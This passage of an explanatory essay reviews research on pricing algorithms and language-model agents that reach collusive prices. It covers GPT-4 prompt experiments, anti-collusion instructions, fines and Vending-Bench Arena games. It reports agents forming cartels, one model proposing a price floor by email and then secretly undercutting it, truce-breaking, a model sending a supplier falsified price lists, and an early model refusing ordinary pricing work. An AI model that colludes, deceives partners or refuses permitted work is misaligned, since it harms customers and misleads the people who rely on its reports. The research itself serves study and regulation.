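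Critics objected that the programs learned too slowly. At middling settings they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down, which is 97 years for a shop that reprices every hour. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* adds that, as of 2024, there was no evidence of widespread use of Q-learning for pricing. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that the rivals also have to run the same program with the same settings from the same moment, which in practice would suggest an explicit agreement. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) partly answers the objection about speed, reporting that better algorithms learn much faster, though only in some runs.

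The other objection was that the programs might not be colluding. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain the high price, and "spurious" if the programs have not learned that undercutting would be profitable. The high prices that the economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found were spurious collusion, because their programs had no memory of past prices and so could not punish undercutting. Calvano and colleagues traced those prices to the programs' method of exploring, which was to begin with inflated estimates for every price and stop experimenting once the estimates looked realistic. Programs that explored at random in the same market learned to charge barely more than cost. Other researchers still doubt that Q-learning produces much genuine collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes firms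 that stay at a high price because they never learn the value of undercutting, and Lambin, of ESSEC Business School, argues that even the apparent punishments are spurious.

Customers pay the same high price whether a program has failed to find a profitable price cut or avoids cutting because rivals would retaliate, but the remedies differ. Improving the program will probably lower the price in the first case. In the second, a better program would still have no reason to cut its price and might collude more reliably.

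### Two GPT-4 agents and a few words of difference

Language models largely remove the objection about time, because a firm can rent one that a developer has already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each firm in the same market its own agent running GPT-4, an OpenAI model. They chose GPT-4 after testing five models as a lone seller, because it was the only one that reliably found the most profitable price. (Another candidate, Claude 2.1, abandoned two of its three runs. In one refusal it wrote that its advice might "take advantage of consumers".)

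The agents had a price history and notes carried over from round to round, but no demand formula, a design that Garra later reused. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, price wars, the law, or the fact that the rival was also a program. Fish and colleagues gave both firms the same prompt in each run. They did 21 runs of 300 rounds for each prompt and compared the last 50 rounds.

Both prompts, P1 and P2, made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore many pricing strategies. P1 also told the agent that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 suggested "possibly risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". P2 also told the agent to settle on a strategy only once it was confident that no other would earn more.

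Prices ended up above the competitive level under both prompts. With P2, they averaged $1.69, which is 0.48 on the collusion index, and each firm earned 28.6 a round, compared with 22.3 under competition. With P1, prices were much higher, exceeding the monopoly price in some runs, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

P2's reminder contains a fact about demand, but it seems to have worked by changing what the agents attended to rather than by telling them something the P1 agents didn't know. Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether a price below the competitor's would typically sell more, and agents with each prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20.

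A firm can also gain by being the only one to use the more aggressive wording, P2. When one agent had P1 and the other P2, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the P2 agent charged less than its rival and earned more. The P1 agent also charged less than it did against another P1 agent.

### Planting sentences in an agent's notes

The agents' notes may help explain why the prompts had different effects. The agents wrote 88,419 sentences of plans, of which 239 mentioned a price war and 221 were about avoiding one. About 60 per cent of those 221 came from P1 agents. But the 221 sentences were only about 0.25 per cent of the total, and what a model writes may have little to do with how it chooses a price.

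To test whether the text affected prices, Fish and colleagues developed a method they call implantation. They rewound a finished run to a round between the second and the thirteenth and replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence. Some of these sentences warned against starting a price war, and others recommended undercutting the competitor. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes, in case these contradicted the new plan. They then compared the price the agent set with the one it had originally set in that round. They repeated this procedure about 7,000 times.

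| Planted sentence | Change in next price, all agents | P1 agents | P2 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

These changes are small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but each is the effect of one sentence on one price. Erasing the other notes may also have had some effect, but the difference of nearly 8 cents between the two rows comes from the sentences, because the experimenters erased the notes in both cases and used the same rounds.

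The last two columns help explain the gap between the prompts. A warning about price wars had less effect on P1 agents, and advice to undercut had less effect on P2 agents, probably because P1 agents were already wary of price wars and P2 agents were already inclined to undercut. P1's wording seems to have made agents cautious about cutting prices even in rounds when their notes never mentioned a price war.

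The agents may also have punished price cuts. In the price records, Fish and colleagues found that after a rival lowered its price by 10 cents, a P1 agent lowered its own by about 1 cent and a P2 agent by about 0.2 cents. They read this as consistent with a reward-punishment strategy that is steeper under P1. But the average response looks too mild to deter anyone. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price by 26 cents gains 7.4 in that round. A rival responding in the P1 proportion would cut its price by less than 3 cents. That would cost the first firm only about 1.4 in the next round if it had gone back to its old price, and less after that. The agents might respond more strongly to a sudden large cut than to ordinary price movements, but we can't tell from the price records alone.

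### Noisy demand, unequal firms and a newer model

Prices stayed above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues made demand fluctuate at random and, in other runs, when they gave one firm a better product. They found that the wording of the prompt had a similar effect in auctions where two bidders valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. In theory, a bidder in such an auction should bid the full value and make no profit. Agents whose prompt pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 per cent for agents reminded that higher bids win more often.

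In the most instructive variation, Fish and colleagues tried to make the agents impatient, since collusion depends on valuing future profit. They rewrote P2 to say that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The average price hardly moved, from $1.689 to $1.685, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that discussing the future, even to play it down, drew the model's attention to it. A simpler explanation is that the new wording does not specify how much less a later profit is worth. In this market, an agent can sustain a price of $1.70 even if it values the next round's profit at less than a fifth of this round's, so it could follow the instruction faithfully and still have good reason to keep its price up.

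In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The newer model also priced well above the competitive level, with an average price of $1.79 and a median of $1.72. Average profit was 27.2, compared with the 32.5 or so that each firm would earn if both held a steady $1.79, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs, between rivals or over time. In a follow-up paper, Fish and other colleagues also found high prices, to varying degrees, with models from Anthropic and Google.

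### What training on profit teaches an agent

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 set these prices without special training. A firm might also train a model on the profit the model earns. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) studied what agents learn from such training, particularly whether they punish price cuts.

They tested this by copying a running market and forcing one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10 per cent for one round. They compared the other firm's next prices with its prices in the original market. Both markets used the same random draws, so any difference came from the cut. A rival that fully matches the cut scores 1. A rival that never punishes and only picks the most profitable price for the current round would still score about 0.4, so only a score clearly above that is evidence of punishment. A definite finding of enforcement also requires that the cut not raise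 the profit of the firm that made it.

Most of the trained agents used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. In each training step, the model played a group of eight parallel sessions and became more likely to choose prices that had earned more than the group's average. Profits in later rounds counted too, so the model could in principle learn that punishing a rival eventually increases profit. Tran and Yu trained separate agents against different rivals and then paired each with a copy of itself.

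| Rival in training | Price when paired with a copy | Copy's response to a 10 per cent cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | $1.50 | None | No |
| One that copies the agent's last price | $2.00 | None | Yes |
| One that often undercuts the monopoly price | $2.00 | Matches it fully | No, in four of nine training runs |

After the agent trained against a copy of itself, its price fell almost to the competitive level. It had learned to add 50 cents to its cost, whatever its rival did. When Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and prices by ten, it still added 50 cents, although the competitive markup was now $4.73.

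The other two kinds of agent charged $2.00, slightly more than the monopoly price, for different reasons. An agent facing a rival that copied its last price learned not to cut, because the rival would soon charge the same low price. But it never learned to respond to a rival's cut. When two of these agents meet, each keeps its price high to avoid retaliation, though neither would retaliate. Either could drop to $1.80 and earn 42.1 in that round, up from 33.3.

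The agent trained against a persistent undercutter learned to match its rival's last price. This made undercutting unprofitable in some pairs of copies, but the enforcement was weak. Cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable, and in two of the nine training runs the copies undercut each other into a price war. Tran and Yu designed the undercutter so that a costly price war would stop it from undercutting for ten rounds. Fighting that war would have earned the agent more than matching, but no agent learned to fight it, because each tried only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses. When Tran and Yu forced the agents to fight in a tenth of their responses during training, every agent learned to do so, though most fought only in situations like those where they had been forced to.

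Among the language models that Tran and Yu tested without training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a forced cut almost exactly, with a score of 1.01, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. Several other models also wrote about them, though less often, but never retaliated. What an agent writes about price wars is therefore poor evidence of what it will do when a rival cuts its price, though the implantation results still show that a warning about price wars can raise an agent's next price.

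Tran and Yu also showed why price records are weak evidence of punishment. They told one model to care only about the current round, which gave it no reason to punish, but its prices still followed its rival's with a coefficient of 0.21, twice what Fish and colleagues found for P1.

### How far the experiments reach

All of these language-model experiments used two firms in a simple market where each immediately saw the other's price. Real markets have more sellers, new entrants, changing costs and loyal customers. The trained models were tiny, and the newest model either team tested at pricing is now a year old. Both firms also usually ran the same model, and Tran and Yu cite work by Keppo and colleagues in which agents colluded less when they differed from each other. Using the same model may be less of a limitation in practice if many sellers rent the same few models. Fish and colleagues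 note that OpenAI's store of customised chatbots already offered several for pricing, which could also give competitors identical prompts.

Studies of German petrol stations and Amazon sellers suggest that pricing algorithms can raise prices, but Calvano and colleagues point out that such studies usually cannot identify the mechanism. The experiments show that agents can reach high prices without exchanging messages, but neither they nor the market studies establish how often this happens in real markets.

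### What an instruction about agreement would miss

A firm that used P1 could truthfully certify that its agent had made no agreement and sent no message to a competitor. A lawyer reviewing the prompt would find only a request to make money and avoid unprofitable actions, which is what most owners want from a sales manager. Yet P1's wording led to higher prices than P2's. Banning that wording would be hard to justify and would achieve little, since prices under P2 were still about halfway to the monopoly level. The failed attempt to make agents impatient suggests that nobody can reliably predict a prompt's effect on prices by reading it.

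An instruction about strategy would miss some cases too. The agents that had learned not to cut their own prices and to ignore rivals' cuts would comply with "Do not punish a rival for cutting its price" while still charging customers $2.00.

Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who does not want to overcharge and asks a chatbot whether it will lead the merchant to collude or form a cartel. When they put this question to ChatGPT in October 2024, it answered that it would not, and explained that setting prices in collaboration with competitors is illegal in many places. They regard this reassurance as an example of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. But the answer may well have been accurate by the law's definition, since the GPT-4 agents in the experiments did not collaborate with anyone either. Both the question and the answer were about agreement,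 so the merchant still would not know whether prices would be high.

Asking "Will you charge more than the competitive price?" would be more relevant, but language models don't reliably predict their own strategies. The merchant would learn more by running the agent against a copy of itself in a simulated market, checking the prices they reach, and then forcing one of them to cut its price. That requires a model of the shop's customers and a guess at what software its competitors use, and few small merchants have either.

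## What happens when the prompt says "do not collude"

Fish and colleagues gave their GPT-4 agents prompts that never mentioned collusion, so the agents may have set high prices only because nobody had asked them to do otherwise. Four later experiments told agents not to collude or gave them a similar instruction. Prices fell almost to cost in one experiment and rose in another. In the other two, the added text helped somewhat or made no reliable difference.

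### The wording of the four instructions

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave the least guidance. They told agents running GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, to avoid colluding, "without specifying how".

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Matthew Riemer and colleagues (2026) used a more specific prompt. They told the agents it was "imperative" to "avoid both intentional and tacit collusion with competitors" in order "to maintain a competitive market". One longer version of the prompt added that fines or penalties "could be catastrophic for the long-term stability of the user's business". Another added a passage from Wikipedia on how cartels work.

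Garra added text to the prompt that began "This market is monitored by an antitrust regulator" and then warned that "sustained supra-competitive pricing patterns may trigger intervention or penalties". The text did not forbid anything or use the word "collusion".

The longest text is the "constitution" in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a page of rules pasted into the prompt. It prohibits collusion, which it defines as "coordinating production quantities with competitors to restrict market output below competitive levels". It also prohibits market division ("specialising on specific products while ceding others to competitors") and "artificially limiting your production to inflate prices". Each firm should instead "compete independently" by choosing the quantities that maximise its own profit, without "announcements or implicit signaling".

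| Experiment | Agents | Without the added text | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 57% above the competitive price | 29% below it |
| Riemer and colleagues | A small DeepSeek model | Average price $1.67 | $1.90 |
| Riemer and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Average price $1.55 | $1.47 |
| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1, prompt P1 | Average price $1.73 | $1.58 |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Six pairings of three models | Severe market division in 50% of runs | 44% of runs |

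The first four rows come from the two-firm market where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.93. The agents in every row also had instructions to maximise profit, so they had to weigh the new text against their main goal.

### The same sentence in a weak model and a strong one

Riemer and colleagues mostly tested agents running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They ran each prompt 20 times, with 300 rounds per run.

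| Prompt for the small DeepSeek model | Average price | Units sold per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.669 | 43.5 | 27.4 |
| Maximise profit; you must collude | $1.782 | 41.5 | 29.5 |
| Maximise profit; avoid collusion | $1.900 | 34.8 | 24.4 |
| The same, with the line about penalties | $1.957 | 33.8 | 24.7 |
| The same, with the Wikipedia passage | $2.068 | 28.8 | 22.4 |
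| Minimise the market price | $1.318 | 48.2 | 15.0 |

On average, agents told to avoid collusion charged more than agents told to collude, but they did not profit from it. Two firms that both held a steady price of $1.90 would each earn 33.7 a round. These firms earned 24.4, so their prices must have varied a good deal, either between the two firms or over time. With the Wikipedia passage, customers paid about 60 cents more than the competitive price, while the firms earned roughly what they would have by competing. The estimates are rough (the $1.90 could be off by 18 cents either way), so the ranking of the three prohibitions is unreliable, but the price increase over the plain profit prompt is probably real.

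The prohibition raised a collusion index based on price from 0.43 to 0.94 but cut one based on profit from 0.44 to 0.19. A researcher who looked only at profit would have concluded that the prohibition reduced collusion.

These results look more like confusion than collusion. Riemer and colleagues suggest "context rot", in which extra text in the prompt makes a model perform worse. Another of their tests supports this. When they disguised the task as algebra, calling the price X and the profit Y, the average price went to $2.83, just under the prompt's ceiling of $2.89. So when this model misreads the task, it tends to price too high. It also followed other simple orders only partway. Agents told to minimise the price stopped 32 cents above cost. The Wikipedia passage may have done extra harm because it lists what a cartel must do "to work successfully", including monitoring its members and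 punishing them, and a weak model could easily take that list as advice.

The same prohibition lowered prices with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. Its agents charged an average of $1.554 with the plain profit prompt and $1.474 when told to avoid collusion. Neither the line about penalties nor the Wikipedia passage changed that result.

However, Riemer and colleagues began each run with both opening prices within 5 cents of the competitive price, so an agent that took the instruction to mean "leave the price alone" would have scored almost perfectly. Starting both agents at $1.93 would be a harder test, since they would have to bring the price down. A firm that adds the instruction to an agent already in use may well be starting from a high price too.

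### Prices that fell too far

GPT-5-mini erred in the other direction, pricing almost at cost when told not to collude. Keppo and colleagues ran each condition five times. Two patient agents, which valued the next round's profit at 95 per cent of the current round's, charged an average of $2.31 without the instruction and $1.04 with it, against a unit cost of $1.

The demand formula is the same as in the worked duopoly, so we can estimate what the instruction cost the firms. Each earns 23.9 a round at the starting price of $2.31 but only 2.2 at $1.04. Obeying the instruction cost them about nine-tenths of their profit. Ordinary competition at $1.47 would have earned each firm 22.3. The starting price was also a poor choice, since it was 39 cents above the monopoly price and earned the firms barely more than competing would have.

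The word "collude" may not explain the overshoot, because GPT-5-mini made the same mistake without the instruction. Keppo and colleagues also ran pairs of short-sighted agents, which gave no weight to future profit and whose prompts did not mention collusion. These agents charged $1.05, when short-sighted agents should settle at $1.47. If both firms charge $1.04, either one could raise its price to about $1.33 and earn 7.8 in that round instead of 2.2, whatever its rival intended.

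The mistake may come from economics textbooks. In the simplest account of price competition, the products are identical, every customer buys from the cheaper firm, and the price falls to cost. A model that takes "do not collude" or "ignore the future" as a cue to compete may therefore price at cost, even though the brands in this market differ. Short-sighted agents running a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model avoided the mistake and settled at $1.472. Keppo and colleagues reported results for the anti-collusion instruction only for GPT-5-mini, so we don't know whether it would have lowered the DeepSeek agents' prices.

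One pair of GPT-5-mini agents did stay close to the competitive price when told not to collude, averaging $1.44, or 2 per cent below it. Only one of the two could see its rival's past prices. That may be the reason, since an agent that cannot see its rival's price cannot follow it down to cost.

### Conduct or price

None of these agents could contact a competitor. If they had taken "collusion" to require an agreement, as it does under the Sherman Act, they would already have been complying and would have had no reason to change their prices. GPT-5.4 did change its prices, so it evidently applied the prohibition to more than agreement. The prompt's wording supports that broader reading because it mentions tacit collusion, which requires no contact.

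An agent could still read the instruction in two ways. It might aim for an outcome, a competitive price. Or it might follow a process, choosing the price that earns the most in the current round without counting on its rival to hold back. When two such agents compete, either reading leads to $1.47. A firm could distinguish the readings in an afternoon by testing its agent against a rival that always charges $1.93. Under the first reading the agent would stay near $1.47, and under the second it would charge $1.66.

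GPT-5-mini's near-cost prices are weak evidence that it treated the prohibition as a rule about outcomes, under which a lower price is always safer. The short-sighted agents priced just as low without any prohibition.

Garra's warning is about price. To heed it, an agent must know where supracompetitive prices begin, and these agents had no demand formula to work that out from. An agent that knows high prices are penalised, but not which prices count as high, will probably lower its prices a little. This happened under P1, the prompt that cautioned against undermining profitability. The collusion index fell from 0.569 to 0.242, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. Under P2, which drew attention to undercutting, prices averaged $1.40 without the warning, already below the competitive level, and rose to $1.45 with it. With only seven runs, that rise could be chance,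 but the warning may also have moved agents towards whatever they took to be a normal price.

The agents' notes are inconclusive. Some agents began to mention antitrust compliance, but P1 agents also kept writing about stable, profitable prices and their competitor's commitment to them. Garra reports that sentences about price wars fell from 1,610 to 503, but the first figure appears to come from 42 runs and the second from 14. If so, the rate fell only from about 38 sentences per run to 36, and the warning hardly changed how often the agents wrote about price wars.

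Threats of surveillance had similarly modest effects on the small DeepSeek model. When Riemer and colleagues told it that the government was monitoring its behaviour for collusion, the average price fell from $1.67 to $1.62. When they said the government was monitoring its thoughts, the price rose to $1.72, and with both warnings it fell to $1.57. The margins of error overlap in every case.

### When dividing the market counts as collusion

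The constitution mixes conduct and outcomes, and the agents that read it were playing a different game. In a quantity-setting market, which economists call a Cournot market, firms decide how much to produce and the price follows from the total. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues took their market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which Lin and colleagues gave two firms two products to make. Firm 1 can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50. Firm 2's costs are the reverse. Each firm can make up to 100 units in all, and the price of each product is

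$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2},$$

where $Q$ is the total that both firms produce of it.

If each firm independently chooses its most profitable quantities, it makes 46.7 units of the product that costs it less to make and 26.7 of the other. Both products then sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and leaves the other to its rival, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. This is market division. Lin and colleagues found that agents running older OpenAI models came close to complete specialisation in all ten runs, without any contact.

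Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the others, for 90 runs per condition. They graded each run from 0, no evidence of collusion, to 4, severe. The constitution lowered the average grade from 3.10 to 3.02. It seemed to help Grok-4 Fast, whose average fell from 3.20 to 2.40, and to make GPT-5 Mini worse, with its average rising from 2.93 to 3.60, though each of those averages comes from 15 runs. In the pricing market, a prohibition had brought the same GPT-5 Mini's prices down almost to cost, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the conflicting results.

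The grading may explain much of the rest, because it uses specialisation and market concentration but not price. Even a competitive firm in this market puts 64 per cent of its output into its cheaper product. A run counts as severe collusion when that share reaches about 84 per cent.

A firm can reach that level without colluding. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled on roughly 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If firm 2 does that, firm 1 earns the most by producing 57.5 units of A and 10 of B, which puts 85 per cent of its output into A. If each firm produces 80 units of its main product and 5 of the other, the experiment would record severe collusion even though both products would sell for $57.50, which is less than the competitive price.

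The constitution forbids the agent to specialise, but also tells it to compete by maximising its own profit. If its rival has specialised, the most profitable independent choice is to specialise too, so the agent cannot obey both instructions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not bind agents under pressure to make a profit. It seems at least as likely that the agents followed the part of the constitution that agreed with their main goal.

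### Adding consequences

Published rules with automatic sanctions curbed collusion much better than the constitution. In this third condition, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had an ordinary program check every round for synchronised changes in output, specialisation and concentration. A firm that triggered the check got a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and eventually a suspension from the market. Rounds of good behaviour earned relief. Each agent's prompt showed its own status and its rival's. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs and the average grade fell to 1.82, with improvements in all six pairings. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs.

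The fines were large enough to outweigh the gains from collusion. Complete market division gains each firm about $356 a round, while a 35 per cent fine on its $1,800 profit costs $630. A firm would therefore do better to compete if it expected that fine in more than about 56 per cent of rounds. With a 100 per cent fine, the threshold falls to about 20 per cent.

But the agents also received instructions that were much easier to act on than a general ban. Each round, they received notices to "diversify across commodities", which also stated how many clean rounds they still needed. The enforcement program also tracked the same measures of specialisation and concentration that the researchers used for grading. So the experiment shows that agents can learn to satisfy a monitor, but not how much of the improvement came from the fines.

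Garra's hidden penalty separates the two, because the agents heard nothing about it. They saw only their profit after a deduction:

$$\text{reported profit} = \pi - \phi X$$

Here $\pi$ is the firm's actual profit, $X$ is a running total of its recent overcharges above the competitive price, and $\phi$ is the chance that a regulator would detect them. That chance rises with the average price over the last 25 rounds, and rises further when prices jump. The design adapts a model by Harrington in which damages that grow with the overcharge deter a cartel better than a fixed fine.

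At a steady monopoly price, $\phi$ would be 0.66 and $X$ about 24.8, making the penalty 16.3 a round. Each firm would keep 17.4, less than the 22.3 it could earn by competing. With this penalty in place, the P1 agents' average price fell to $1.51 and their collusion index to 0.080. Garra searched their notes and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator.

Some collusion was still profitable despite the penalty. If both firms had held a price of $1.65, each would have earned about 26.9 after the deduction. The agents ended up well below that price, so they probably reacted to disappointing profits when prices rose rather than working out the most profitable price under the penalty formula, which a more capable agent might do.

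Fines also need to depend on the overcharge. Riemer and colleagues had a second copy of the small DeepSeek model act as a warden that could fine the firms, with orders to keep prices low while fining as little as possible. The fines took about 4 per cent of the firms' profit, and the average price fell only from $1.67 to $1.64. By the end of Garra's runs, the hidden penalty took only about 5 per cent of the P1 agents' profit, but it would have taken nearly half the profit of agents that held the monopoly price.

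A regulator who wanted to copy this would first have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could simply calculate.

### Rivals that differ, and a third seller

Sometimes prices fall without any prohibition because the firms' agents are mismatched. Keppo and colleagues used the larger DeepSeek model in their main experiments. They varied one factor at a time and ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run.

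| Agents in the market | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one does not | $1.58 |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 |
| A larger and a smaller language model | $1.78 |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 |
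| Four patient agents | $1.63 |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 |

Only the difference in model size left the price almost unchanged. In a typical run with models of different sizes, the larger model held a steady price early on and the smaller one gradually matched it. The Q-learning programs never settled into a stable high price with the language model. In its written reasoning, the language model described trying to encourage cooperation, but the programs did not reciprocate.

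Unequal access to data had a large effect. In a typical run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices chose $1.60 and stayed there. The other agent tried a higher price, got no response, and settled on $1.55 to take some of its rival's customers.

Keppo and colleagues had predicted a fall from a simple model in which a rival notices a price cut only with probability $\rho$. For the two-firm market, with the monopoly price as the target, the patience needed to keep prices up becomes

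$$\delta \ge \frac{7.42}{7.42 + 11.46\,\rho}.$$

The patience threshold stays at 0.39 if the rival always notices a price cut and rises to 0.56 if it notices half the time. It exceeds these agents' patience of 0.95 only when the rival misses more than 96 per cent of cuts. Since an agent can also detect a cut from its own sales, the model's prediction is in the right direction, but its explanation is probably wrong. The blind agent seems to have stopped competing or cooperating and just picked a price. GPT-5-mini was also less sensitive to the missing data. Without the anti-collusion instruction, its unequal pair still charged 42 per cent more than the competitive price.

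Keppo and colleagues understate the overcharges in larger groups because they compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two firms. Five sellers then look almost competitive, at only 3 per cent above the benchmark. But the competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about $1.37 with three, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Measured against those prices, the overcharges are 46, 23 and 15 per cent. The three agents' price of $2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for a market with three firms.

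Garra's third seller lowered prices, whereas the one Keppo and colleagues added raised them. Garra's was a simple program that drew a random price between $1.43 and $1.52 each round, regardless of what the other sellers charged. The two language-model agents then charged $1.33 under P1 and $1.29 under P2, both below that market's competitive price of $1.39. The results probably differ because Keppo and colleagues added another patient agent that would keep its price high, while Garra added one that never would.

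### If only one firm obeys

That random seller behaved much as an obedient agent might, pricing close to the competitive level whatever its rivals did. The test with that seller is also the closest of these experiments to a real firm's situation, because a firm can write only its own agent's prompt, whereas the researchers gave the anti-collusion text to every agent in the market.

Riemer and colleagues also provide indirect evidence from an experiment in which they made agents more or less competitive by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity while it wrote. Doing this to one of two agents still moved the average price in the intended direction, but doing it to one of three had no clear effect. Keppo and colleagues' results with GPT-5-mini are less encouraging. Two short-sighted agents had charged $1.05, but when one was paired with a patient agent, the average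 price was $2.00. This means an agent that prices low against a copy of itself may still follow a different rival's prices up.

The table shows what would happen next in the two-firm market if an agent kept to its price. It uses the prices that three models reached when both firms had the instruction, but assumes that the other firm now has no such instruction and responds with the price that earns it the most in a single round.

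| Obedient agent's price | Model that charged it | Rival's best reply | Obedient firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | GPT-5.4 | $1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| $1.04 | GPT-5-mini | $1.33 | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| $1.90 | Small DeepSeek model | $1.65 | 20.6 | 40.3 |

In the first row, one obedient firm is enough to make the whole market competitive. If its agent drops to $1.47 while the rival still charges $1.93, the obedient firm at first earns 36.8 a round, up from 33.7 when both prices were high. Once the rival reacts, both firms earn 22.3. The obedient firm has then lost a third of its former profit by avoiding high prices that the Sherman Act does not forbid.

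In the second row, customers do very well and the obedient firm makes almost nothing, so its owner would soon delete the instruction. The outcome in the third row is the hardest for an owner to notice, because the firm still earns nearly what it would under competition and its records contain clear orders to the agent not to collude. But its customers pay $1.90, and the rival can charge 18 cents more than the competitive price and still take most of the market.

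## Agents that can write to their competitors

A pricing agent with an email account can propose a price to a rival and have the rival accept, which the agents in the two-firm market could not do. The legal test for agreement then applies directly, and the evidence is in the agent's sent emails. The fullest record of agents in this position comes from a simulation of several vending machines on a street in San Francisco.

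### The vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in long-running jobs, describes the basic simulation in *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and one vending machine. For a simulated year, it looks for wholesalers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its spot. Andon Labs tells the agent in its prompt that profit is the primary goal and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

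In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. Each agent is scored separately, but they can email and trade with one another, and Andon Labs notes that they may collaborate "if they so choose". According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, the arena prompt in that model's test also warned that only the most profitable agents would continue after the year.

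In a July 2026 game, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot to sell drinks that all three were buying at $1.50 a bottle. According to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed by email that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

One cent was enough because customers in the arena almost always buy the cheapest option. If the three machines together sell 30 bottles a day and all charge $2.15, each agent sells ten and makes a $6.50 profit. An agent that alone drops to $2.14 can sell all 30 and make $19.20. Сизов (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a fine or disqualification.

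Sol's cheating would not have helped its owner in court, because under the Sherman Act the offence is complete once the firms agree, whether or not anyone charges the agreed price.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5

Andon has tested most of the major models of 2026 in the arena. The rivals changed from test to test, so the results are not a ranking of the models.

| Model | Collusion that Andon found |
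|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Organised a cartel with all three rivals |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices and divided markets, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| Claude Fable 5 | The only model to initiate collusion in five arena runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | None in four arena games |

According to Claude World, the models Opus 4.6 recruited included an older Claude model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Futurism reports that the price of water rose to $3 and that Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

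Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, in a different set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. That gap is suggestive but not conclusive, because two models equally inclined to collude would differ by at least this much about one time in ten by chance. Fable 5 also wrote to other agents roughly six times as often as Opus 4.8, and its emails were more than twice as likely to be about coordination. Despite its cartels, Fable 5 finished behind two other models in the arena: Opus 4.8, which accepted its offers, and GPT-5.5, which never did.

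TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 noted at one point that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed splitting products between the machines or setting price floors. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. The agent had to make each truce before it could break it, so those 11 should not be counted as good behaviour.

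By contrast, its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, also without colluding. But since none of the three models colluded, the games are probably weak evidence of how Opus 5.5 would respond to a tempting offer from a rival. Opus 5.5 was also still not honest in general. It sent one supplier a list of "previous" prices that it had made by multiplying its real ones by about 0.79.

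### Nobody told them not to

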